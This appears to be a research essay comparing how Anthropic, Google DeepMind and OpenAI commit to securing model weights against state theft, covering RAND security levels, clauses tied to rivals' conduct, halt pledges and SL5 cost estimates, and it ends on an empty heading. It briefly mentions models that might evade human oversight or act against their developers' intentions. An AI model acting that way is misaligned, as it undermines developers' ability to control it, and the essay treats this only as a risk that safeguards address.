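The framework never defines or measures these costs. They presumably include slower research, because SL4 puts barriers between the weights and the people who work with them. Some may also fall on users. When it introduced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that tiered security struck a balance between reducing risk and "fostering access and innovation". Access can extend to publishing a model's weights, which makes protecting them against theft pointless. Google may accept a model without the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing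 the weights outweigh the risks. As written, this exception covers even a model that could automate all of Google's AI research.

Google is right to weigh these drawbacks, since delaying research can delay medicines or safety work. But without even a rough estimate of them, outsiders cannot check why they are too great for a model that states might steal for cyberattacks but acceptable for one that automates research. Google would also bear many of these drawbacks itself, which gives it a motive to overestimate them.

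The condition about the rest of the field follows from the same trade-off. SL4 would slow Google's research whatever its rivals did, but it would benefit society less if a thief could take a similar model from another developer.

### How Google changed the condition

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google did not make its security measures conditional on what other developers did. In version 2.0, it presented certain security measures as recommendations "for the industry collectively" and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This caveat applied to the whole framework, so Google had reserved the right not to adopt even SL2 if others did not adopt similar protocols.

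Google removed that warning in version 3.0, which on its own made the framework firmer. Google still holds that its security measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and that the recommended levels are otherwise "of limited social utility". It is describing how much good the measures would do, without warning that it might not take them.

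Google's wording is not quite consistent, however. In the same sentence as the "only if" claim, Google writes that the measures are "most effective" when the whole industry adopts them, which implies that they would still do some good if only some companies did. If so, Google has a reason to improve its security before everyone else agrees to do the same.

For SL4 alone, Google adds that the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google introduced this sentence in version 2.0 and has kept it in both later versions. The "must" applies to the field as a group and does not require any company to act first.

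Google has also weakened its language about stopping work. It wrote in version 1.0 that it "would" put work on hold or take other steps if protections were not ready, and in version 2.0 only that its response "may" involve a pause. Since version 3.0, it has instead listed conditions under which it considers a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". This implies that Google would stop if it could not meet the conditions, but it no longer says so directly.

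In version 3.1, Google added another form of delay. It said it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific protections, because it cannot always anticipate the right ones for models beyond the current frontier. Waiting lets Google respond to the threats it faces at that point. But if SL4 requires new hardware or rebuilt data centres, a company that waits that long will have a model that needs SL4 long before it has the protection.

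### Accepting a model because rivals are no better protected

The two main ways Google can accept a model's security are to apply the level it recommends or to "otherwise assess" that its existing security is adequate. For example, it may find that its existing protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". This is a marginal risk argument, like the one Anthropic sometimes allows itself.

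Suppose Google trains a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. Two rivals have similar models, and all three companies guard their weights at SL3, one level below the SL4 that Google recommends.

Google could hold the model back until it had built SL4. Or it could compare its security with its rivals', find that all three companies are at SL3, judge its own security adequate, and continue developing the model. To release the model, or use it for high-risk work inside the company, Google would also need a safety case, an argument that measures such as monitoring had reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Whether it only continued development or also released or used the model this way, it would have followed its framework without reaching SL4. Meanwhile, a leading state's routine operation against any of the three companies could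 have ten times the budget of the attacks SL3 is designed to stop.

If the rivals had the same rule, each company could cite the security of the other two, and all three could stay at SL3 indefinitely. If one rival then moved to SL4, Google could still cite the other, because Google does not specify whether it must match the best-protected comparable model or only the worst. Google could no longer make the comparison once both rivals had reached SL4, or if it were the first company to build such a model. But matching other models is only one example of how Google might judge its security adequate, so even then it could look for another justification.

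Google introduced this rule in version 3.0 and made the surrounding text slightly stricter in version 3.1, seven months later. The list of conditions used to begin with "if, for example", which left room for Google to accept a model on grounds it had not listed, and now begins with "if". But Google also extended the matching rule to a new, lower threshold for models that might evade human oversight, and it recommends no security level for that threshold.

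Version 2.0 had a narrower exception. Google could adjust a recommended security level if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google replaced that test with whether similar, publicly available models "have weaker security applied". Google could then recommend less security because other developers' security was weaker, even if their models had already contributed to serious harm.

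Anthropic must sometimes publish a comparison with its competitors' safeguards, but Google makes no similar promise. Google aims to share information with governments if a model that has reached a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. However, it may conclude that no such risk exists if it has already judged its security adequate.

The decision would also rest almost entirely with Google. The GovAI staff member criticised the company for not specifying who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts would take part. Google would have to judge its rivals' security from limited information, and no outsider would have a defined role in checking that judgment.

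## OpenAI's position: specify the top tier's safeguards when the tier comes near

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For models that reach High, it lists required protections but does not identify the attackers they should stop. It sets no security standard for models that reach Critical, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified one. Anthropic and Google both recommend roughly RAND's SL4 for their most dangerous models, but OpenAI has not named a RAND level in any version of its framework.

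### Security against "relevant actors"

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would rate each model twice, before and after applying safeguards. The rating before safeguards would guide its security measures, which makes sense because many safeguards would no longer apply to a stolen model.

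If a model reached high risk before safeguards were applied, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company promised to harden its security by that point. It aimed to stop anyone from bypassing its safeguards by exfiltrating the model, or copying it out. This might involve restricting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI's own security team would assess the result.

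OpenAI did not list the attackers it had in mind, but two hypothetical scenarios show how it meant to identify them. In one, a model reaches high risk for persuasion, and OpenAI has to prevent theft by "relevant actors", likely to include foreign disinformation groups. In the other, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach critical risk for cybersecurity within six months. It stops training until it has enough safeguards, and it protects the model against theft by "all newly relevant actors". Those would presumably include foreign intelligence services if the model could break into military systems, though OpenAI did not mention them.

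The beta also had a general rule that OpenAI could develop a model further only if safeguards kept its risk at "high" or below, except for work that improved safety. It described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

### What OpenAI requires at High

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the scale to High and Critical and the areas to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

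OpenAI requires security controls while it is developing a High model, whereas most safeguards against misuse can wait until it releases the model to outsiders. This is sensible, because an attacker can steal a model before its release. The required practices fall into six areas:

| Area | Examples of required practices |
| --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | Map the ways an attacker could reach or misuse a model, and update the analysis regularly |
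| Layered defences | Data centre security, separated networks, isolated workloads, encryption |
| Access | Permissions limited to what a job requires, multi-factor authentication, regular reviews |
| Development and supply chain | Code analysis, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, vetting of suppliers |
| Operations | Round-the-clock incident response, patching, simulated attacks |
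| Auditing | Regular outside audits, with summaries for the public |

The practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services. OpenAI also aligns its security with general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. These standards were not written for model weights, and OpenAI acknowledges that standards specific to AI are still "nascent".

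For High models, OpenAI names measures but no class of attacker, roughly the reverse of what Google did for SL4. An auditor can check that OpenAI patches its software and reviews access, but cannot tell from the framework how strong an attack the whole system should withstand. The list includes neither confidential computing nor a hardware limit on outgoing data, both of which RAND recommends at SL4. Many of the practices, such as keeping access "strictly limited", also let OpenAI decide how much protection to provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards in general.

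### The missing standard at Critical

A model reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of severe harm that has no ready precedent. For biological weapons, the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. For cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. For self-improvement, it could fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI advancing five times as fast as it did in 2024 for several months.

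In all three areas, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". This instruction is more direct than Google's current wording and includes no condition about what other developers do.

The instruction ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, which is easier than meeting it. A second rule partly closes this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the models. OpenAI therefore has to write a standard and have adequate protection in place before it continues development, but it has not defined what would be adequate.

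OpenAI doesn't define "further development" either. It could mean all training of the model that reached Critical, only training that makes the model more capable, or work on its successors too. The beta allowed safety work to continue, but version 2 has no such exception. Read strictly, the rule would stop OpenAI from training a Critical model to behave better, which OpenAI probably did not intend. The instruction also appears in a column of "guidelines", a term that sounds less binding than the instruction's wording.

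OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to resume work. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can act without it, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. OpenAI does not have to get outside approval for the standard, or publish it before work resumes.

OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", and models that act against their developer's intentions. It gives no other description of the attackers for Critical, and this one is as broad as its description for High.

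### Adjusting to a less careful rival

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Its reasoning resembles Google's: such a model could raise the danger to the world and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can then adjust its safeguards for that area of capability only if:

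- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed one but not released it, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm.

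OpenAI's clause is stricter than Google's because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than a rival, whereas Google's accepts matching. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI guards a model at SL4 and a rival guards a similar one at SL2. OpenAI could drop to SL3 and remain more protective. The rival could not then drop to SL1, because it would already be less protective than OpenAI.

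A careless rival could still lead OpenAI to lower its security almost to the rival's level. In the extreme case, the rival publishes its weights, so any protection against theft is stronger than the rival's, and the limit on overall risk becomes the main constraint. That limit would constrain OpenAI if its model were clearly more capable than the published one, because stealing it would give an attacker something new. If the two were about equal, a theft would give an attacker little new, and OpenAI could more easily justify weaker security.

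The clause lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires, but OpenAI has not specified that level for Critical models, so it is unclear how the clause would apply to them today. On the most natural reading, OpenAI would still have to write a standard before continuing, though it could set a lower one because of what its rivals had done.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those models are protected. OpenAI does not apply the clause's three conditions to this judgment, so a rival's weak security could influence it without public acknowledgement.

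### A second framework and a promised revision

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers weight security more directly than version 2 does. The company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access in detail, and uses controls such as multi-person approval. It limits how fast authorised staff can query the models, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what can leave the environments where models run. Outside assessors test the controls.

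These are useful details, and some of the measures would slow down an insider or a spy. But OpenAI again does not specify which attackers the measures should stop, and it applies the same list to every tier of risk. The third tier for cyberattacks repeats version 2's definition of Critical almost word for word, yet it requires no stronger protection against theft. The document also does not repeat the instruction to halt development until a Critical standard exists. One improvement is that OpenAI must publish material changes to this document, with its reasons, within 30 days.

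In August 2026, shortly after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

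As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision of Version 2, which is almost 20 months old. The company had promised to review it at least once a year, but a review does not have to lead to changes. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

OpenAI described stricter security for its research systems in the August post, including stronger isolation of workloads and networks. Version 2 doesn't require the Critical standard to appear in the framework, so the company could argue that it has specified the standard elsewhere. But the post does not identify the class of attacker that the new measures should withstand.

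### The case for specifying late

OpenAI does not explain in version 2 why it left the Critical standard unwritten, but its later changes to the framework support waiting. Axios noted that many of the company's concerns were theoretical when it first wrote the framework. In the 16 months between the beta and version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. It also redefined Critical for cybersecurity, from a model that could exploit flaws "across all software projects" to one that could do so in many well-protected critical systems. If OpenAI had written detailed security standards for its top tier in 2023, the standard for dangerously persuasive models would have become unnecessary, and the one for cybersecurity would have been written for a threshold that later changed.

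Defences change too. OpenAI now expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". A standard written in 2023 might have required teams of human analysts for work that software can now do faster. OpenAI has also revised its view of the risks with experience. It used to concentrate its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, but by August 2026 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. An earlier standard might have kept its staff working to the old priorities.

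The duty to halt makes waiting to write the standard much easier to defend. Under version 2, work stops if there is no standard, so delay holds up OpenAI's own work and gives the company a reason to prepare. A weak standard written early could be worse, since meeting it would let work resume. Anthropic and Google have both weakened their promises to stop, so on paper OpenAI has kept the firmest default of the three.

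This argument works better for training and release than for theft. By the time a model reaches Critical, its weights exist, and halting development does not stop a state from copying them. OpenAI has recognised since the beta that the defences have to come first, writing there that hardening security needs "adequate lead time". In version 2, it explained that it must make significant progress on security investments at High to be ready for Critical self-improvement. It also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, but this helps only if the forecast leaves enough time to build them.

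The case for waiting is also stronger for choosing defences than for specifying the attacker they must stop. Nobody could be sure in 2025 which defences would work best against a state two years later. But OpenAI could have decided whether a Critical model needed protection against routine state operations or top-priority ones, and chosen the defences later. RAND had defined both kinds of operation in 2024.

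## The critics' position: a standard without content or date binds no one

Critics of the frameworks argue that a company gives up nothing by promising protection against states if it never defines that protection. A commitment constrains a company only if other people can tell when the company has broken it. A company can't break a standard that has no content, or one that applies only after every rival has adopted it. Defences against states also take years to build, so a company that puts off defining them has in effect decided to do without them when its models first need them. Most critics make only part of this argument, and they usually apply it to a framework as a whole rather than to security against states in particular.

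### Recognising a failure

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. ailabwatch, the account of a project that grades AI companies on safety, objected that this phrase would fit any dangerous capability and does not specify how much assurance is enough. It raised a similar objection to the security controls for High models, because outsiders cannot judge a company's security from principles such as giving staff only the access they need. It wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand and those it did not. OpenAI could also report that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

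Anthropic's current recommendations have a similar problem, because they ask developers for a "strong argument" that theft will not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong. In Anthropic's case it is presumably Anthropic, and a company that badly wants to proceed can always convince itself that its argument is strong. Mowshowitz concedes that the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, has its own dangers.

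A company can still weaken a precise standard, but outsiders can see the change. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. Critics could compare the two lists and judge the reason. The removal of ASL-4 in 2026 was harder to judge because nobody could tell how much protection Anthropic had taken away.

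While ASL-4 was undefined, people also formed very different ideas of what Anthropic had promised. Mowshowitz collected statements from both sides in a companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the first version of the policy by pointing to "a commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic staff telling him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not.

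Habryka was describing private conversations, and Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions for pausing were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. But Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

### Conditions that depend on rivals

A company that promises to adopt SL4 once every rival has adopted it breaks the promise only if every rival adopts SL4 and the company does not. As with Google's matching rule, several companies could keep such promises without any of them reaching SL4.

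Long before version 3, Anthropic's policy had a condition about rivals that GovAI calls an escape clause. In 2023, the condition covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

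Before version 3, Anthropic started from strong protection and could reduce it if rivals were careless. It now starts from ASL-3 and has to go further only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about each other's security, so the starting point will probably determine the level of protection in most cases. Uncertainty about rivals used to be a reason for Anthropic to keep its protection strong and is now a reason to stay at ASL-3.

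OpenAI's Critical tier is a partial exception to the claim that nobody can break an undefined standard, because OpenAI must halt until the standard exists. The critics' objection still applies to the standard OpenAI then writes.

Vague promises may also carry less legal risk, because a developer that has specified less has less to violate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Mowshowitz wondered whether legal risk was why Anthropic had put its plans into "public goals" instead of commitments. That is speculation, and the wording of Anthropic's main policy may matter less in court than he suspects, because Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal obligations.

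### Waiting as a decision

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should already have most of the security controls it lists for High models, because it needs them "before the model is there to be stolen". The same reasoning applies more strongly to protection against states, which takes longer to build. ailabwatch likewise wanted OpenAI to have a plan that would at least give it the option of SL5.

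In Anthropic's case, Mowshowitz worries that a company with no duty to stop will invest too little in precautions and will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause. These are predictions about incentives, and he offers no spending figures to support them. But the critics have some direct evidence of Anthropic's thinking, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has defended it in public. As Mowshowitz reads him, Karnofsky does not think that being unable to prevent the theft of its weights is a reason for Anthropic to slow down, even once its models dramatically accelerate AI research.

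However, a company can build defences without publishing a standard. Anthropic has tested isolated research environments, and OpenAI has strengthened the isolation of its research systems. A company without a written standard may therefore still be protected when it needs to be, but outsiders can't tell whether its work will protect it against a state or be finished in time.

### Five questions for a security promise

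The critics' complaints suggest five questions to ask about any promise to protect model weights:

- **Content:** Does the company name the attackers it must stop or the measures it must have, precisely enough for an auditor to find them missing?
- **Trigger:** Does the promise take effect at an event that people outside the company could recognise?
- **Date:** Must the protection exist by a fixed time, or before a fixed step such as further training?
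- **Consequence:** Must the company stop work or give something up if the protection is missing?
- **Outside check:** Does someone independent examine the protection?

The table applies them to one lower-tier and one top-tier promise from each company. It covers only what the companies have written in their frameworks, so a company with excellent security could still do badly.

| Promise | Content | Trigger | Date | Consequence | Outside check |
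| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, lower: maintain ASL-3 | Mostly: existing protections are the minimum | Yes: already in force | Yes: now | No: only a duty to report changes | Partly: yearly review of procedures |
| Anthropic, top: research on extreme security, with SL4 recommended to the industry | Partly: names SL4 without promising it | Partly: Anthropic judges | No | Partly: delay in two scenarios about rivals | Partly: outside review of some Risk Reports |
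| Google, lower: Security Level 2+ for help with weapons | Mostly: a RAND goal and example measures | Partly: Google judges | Partly: by implication, before further work | Partly: an implied stop, with exceptions | No |
| Google, top: SL4 for automated AI research | Partly: names the attackers but few measures | Partly: Google judges | Partly: by implication, before further work | Partly: an implied stop, with exceptions | No |
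| OpenAI, lower: controls for High | Partly: names measures but no class of attacker | Partly: OpenAI judges | Yes: during development | Partly: release depends on adequate safeguards | Yes: regular audits with public summaries |
| OpenAI, top: a future standard for Critical | No | Partly: includes one measurable sign | Yes: before further development | Yes: halt | No |

None of the six promises meets every criterion, and the top tier is not always the weaker one. OpenAI attaches its firmest consequence, a halt, to the tier for which it has not defined a security standard. Google names the attackers its top tier should protect against but leaves itself several ways to proceed without that protection. A promise that combined OpenAI's halt with Google's SL4 standard would be close to binding, though it would still lack an outside check.

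Anthropic's lower commitment looks solid because the protections already exist, but the company states no consequence for failing to meet it. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could no longer meet even this commitment. The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and the company explicitly excludes substantive outcomes.

A trigger that outsiders can measure may also come too late. OpenAI's measurable sign of Critical self-improvement, several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, could mean a new generation of models every four weeks. Mowshowitz calculated that at that pace the company would go through about three more generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold, and probably more, since each new model could speed up the work further. OpenAI's earlier sign, a superhuman AI research scientist,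 is harder to measure.

Even a good written commitment depends on the company keeping it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but ailabwatch says it ignored this promise. OpenAI now decides for itself whether to seek outside evaluation, a policy ailabwatch considers weaker but more honest. The security audits in the table are a separate promise.

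### How outside graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation focused on AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them for consistency.

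The criteria for security do not score protection against states separately, but several cover what the critics complain about. The scores for the three companies were:

| Criterion | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States how secure the weights must be at each capability level | Below 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Shows that its security measures are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 25% |
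| Has outsiders verify that they are sufficient | 25% | No substantive process | 25% |
| Will halt development if it cannot meet its standard | 50% | 25% or below | 50% |
| Whole framework | 34% | 20% | 33% |

Google scores best on the target and OpenAI scores much better on halting, as in the five-question table. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down for not stating what level of security would be sufficient, and noted that Anthropic had not defined its target for ASL-4. Anthropic's score of 50 per cent on halting was based on a promise to pause. It has since dropped that promise, so it would presumably score lower today.

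G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, received the highest score for stating a security target, 90 per cent. It wrote that malicious organisations, including state-sponsored ones, should be "highly unlikely" to obtain its weights. This is some evidence that a company can put such a target in writing, although SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework. Writing a target is also much easier than meeting it, and the researchers graded only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed or whether the company kept it.

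The scores are low partly because the researchers used a benchmark they call aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, well above the highest actual score, Anthropic's 34 per cent. Two other gradings, by AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, rank some companies differently. They also count things such as published research and reports on individual models, so they are less useful for judging whether a framework binds the company that wrote it.

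### Whether an open goal is better than a false promise

Anthropic's defenders reply that an honest goal is better than a promise the company will not keep. GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise, paused when it could not meet the standard, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, which GovAI prefers. Mowshowitz agrees that it is better for Anthropic to break the promise openly now than silently just before a release. He adds that hardly any of the critics want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would.

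This is a good reason to withdraw a promise Anthropic could not keep, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced it with so little. GovAI suggests two firmer commitments Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals: minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval for models above a certain capability level.

Admitting that a promise has been dropped does not undo its effects either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. In his view, the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions turn unfavourable. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said Anthropic had meant it to make regulation more likely.

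Karnofsky sees an advantage in Risk Reports that cannot block a release, because their authors have less reason to play down what they find. One critic cited by Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure a model accurately when the result might force a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. Both arguments are reasons to have someone outside the company measure the model.

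Another reply is that people can grade published goals. GovAI thinks Anthropic's Roadmap makes the company's plans easier to assess than ASL-4 did, which is fair, since ASL-4 had no content to check. But Anthropic chooses the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because the company cannot reach it. Mowshowitz calls such aspirations "weak precommitment devices" that make a company more likely to act but do little to hold it to the plan once it changes its mind.

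Thomas's other defence is that detailed commitments made years ahead worked badly because nobody could specify sensible thresholds so early. He considers it something of a success that Anthropic learned this from a voluntary policy, before governments had written the thresholds into law. OpenAI later dropped or rewrote several of the categories in its 2023 framework, which supports his argument.

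The critics can accept this and still ask a company to name the attacker it will stop. That part of a standard has gone out of date much less than thresholds and lists of measures have. For example, Google has recommended SL4 for fully automated research in every version of its framework since February 2025.

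## What it would cost, and how long it would take, to stop a state

The critics' claim that waiting amounts to a decision is true only if the defences take longer to build than dangerous models take to arrive. Few people have published estimates of how long the defences would take to build, and fewer have estimated their cost. Most of the estimates concern SL5, the level meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations. None gives a separate cost or completion date for SL4, the level Anthropic and Google recommend for their most dangerous models.

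### What RAND judged possible in 2024

RAND concluded in 2024, from expert interviews and published material, that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It gave no cost figure or number of years for reaching SL4 or SL5. It said only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and that some SL5 work, such as redesigning data centres, "may require years to implement".

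RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that several SL5 measures would therefore have to be developed first. But it left out of SL5 any measure that needed novel research or might turn out to be unworkable, so most of SL5 was engineering that nobody had yet done.

The main exception was serving customers. RAND thought that companies needed more research and development before they could run public products at SL5. It recommended building a device for AI models similar to a hardware security module, which resists tampering and uses secret keys without revealing them. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed hardware that enforces the protection of weights as a research priority.

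RAND also expected SL5 to require help from the national security community. One reason is that its SL5 list includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most restricted intelligence. A company cannot grant government security clearances or see what intelligence agencies know about a job applicant. Governments also have some anti-tamper technology they have not shared with industry, and they employ hackers of their own, who know from experience how state hackers work.

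RAND warned that SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels and might require changes to data centres. Confidential computing, one of the main SL4 measures, was not ready for production use in mid-2024, but RAND considered it feasible in the near term.

### Later estimates

The only dollar figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for a national programme by Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND report. It estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, would need "tens of billions in funding". Nevo shows no calculation, and the figure seems to cover whole facilities, which would cost a great deal even with ordinary security. Nobody has published the extra cost of the security alone, which would be $5 billion if, to use invented figures, an ordinary site cost $20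 billion and a secure one $25 billion.

Nevo wanted the government to run the programme over two to three years. It would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, before building at full scale. Nevo did not say whether the two to three years included finishing the large sites.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has done the most detailed work. It aims to give AI developers the option of SL5, so that a company that had made the slow preparations could switch to it quickly. The switch should take three to six months, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group. The institute also thought that, without a change of course, SL5 would likely arrive only after AI systems had begun to automate AI research.

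In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, gave its target as three years. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. She thought the necessary construction should happen within one to two years and that the effort was already about three years late. She also said that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to work together, which suggests a company could reach SL4 by itself.

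In March 2026, the Task Force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only the measures that companies must plan years ahead. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". They thank contributors including Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, so the people responsible for guarding the weights had access to a detailed account of the measures that take years. Being thanked does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

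Other estimates rest on individual judgement. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post written in a personal capacity by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put companies at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the longest figure, five years of research and development. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had no plausible way to withstand state-backed programmes within about two years unless it paused AI development, potentially for years, or restricted its work enough to have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a less specific estimate, that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

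| Source | Lead time | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | Years for some SL5 work | No figure | Expert interviews and literature |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Three years to make SL5 an option | No figure | Target of the Task Force |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years for a national programme | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | Policy proposal, no calculation shown |
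| *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, 2025 | At least several years for a reduced SL5 | No figure | One researcher's reading of RAND's list |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Possibly five years for SL5 | "Massive investment" | A speaker's judgement |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, February 2026 | More than about two years without a pause | No figure | Experience inside Anthropic |
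| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 with an immediate start | No figure | Workshops with developers, officials and data centre operators |

The estimates roughly agree on a range of two to five years, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them build on RAND's list and none comes from a finished project. Their sources also have a stake in the matter, since the Task Force exists to promote SL5 and Karnofsky was defending a policy that had just dropped the requirement.

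The prices are missing partly because nobody can cost a building accurately without a design, and the designs are only now appearing. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held a workshop on data centre security in July, with talks scheduled on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's SL5 work. NIST's own guidance on securing AI data centres was still an initial draft in August, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

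### Where the cost falls

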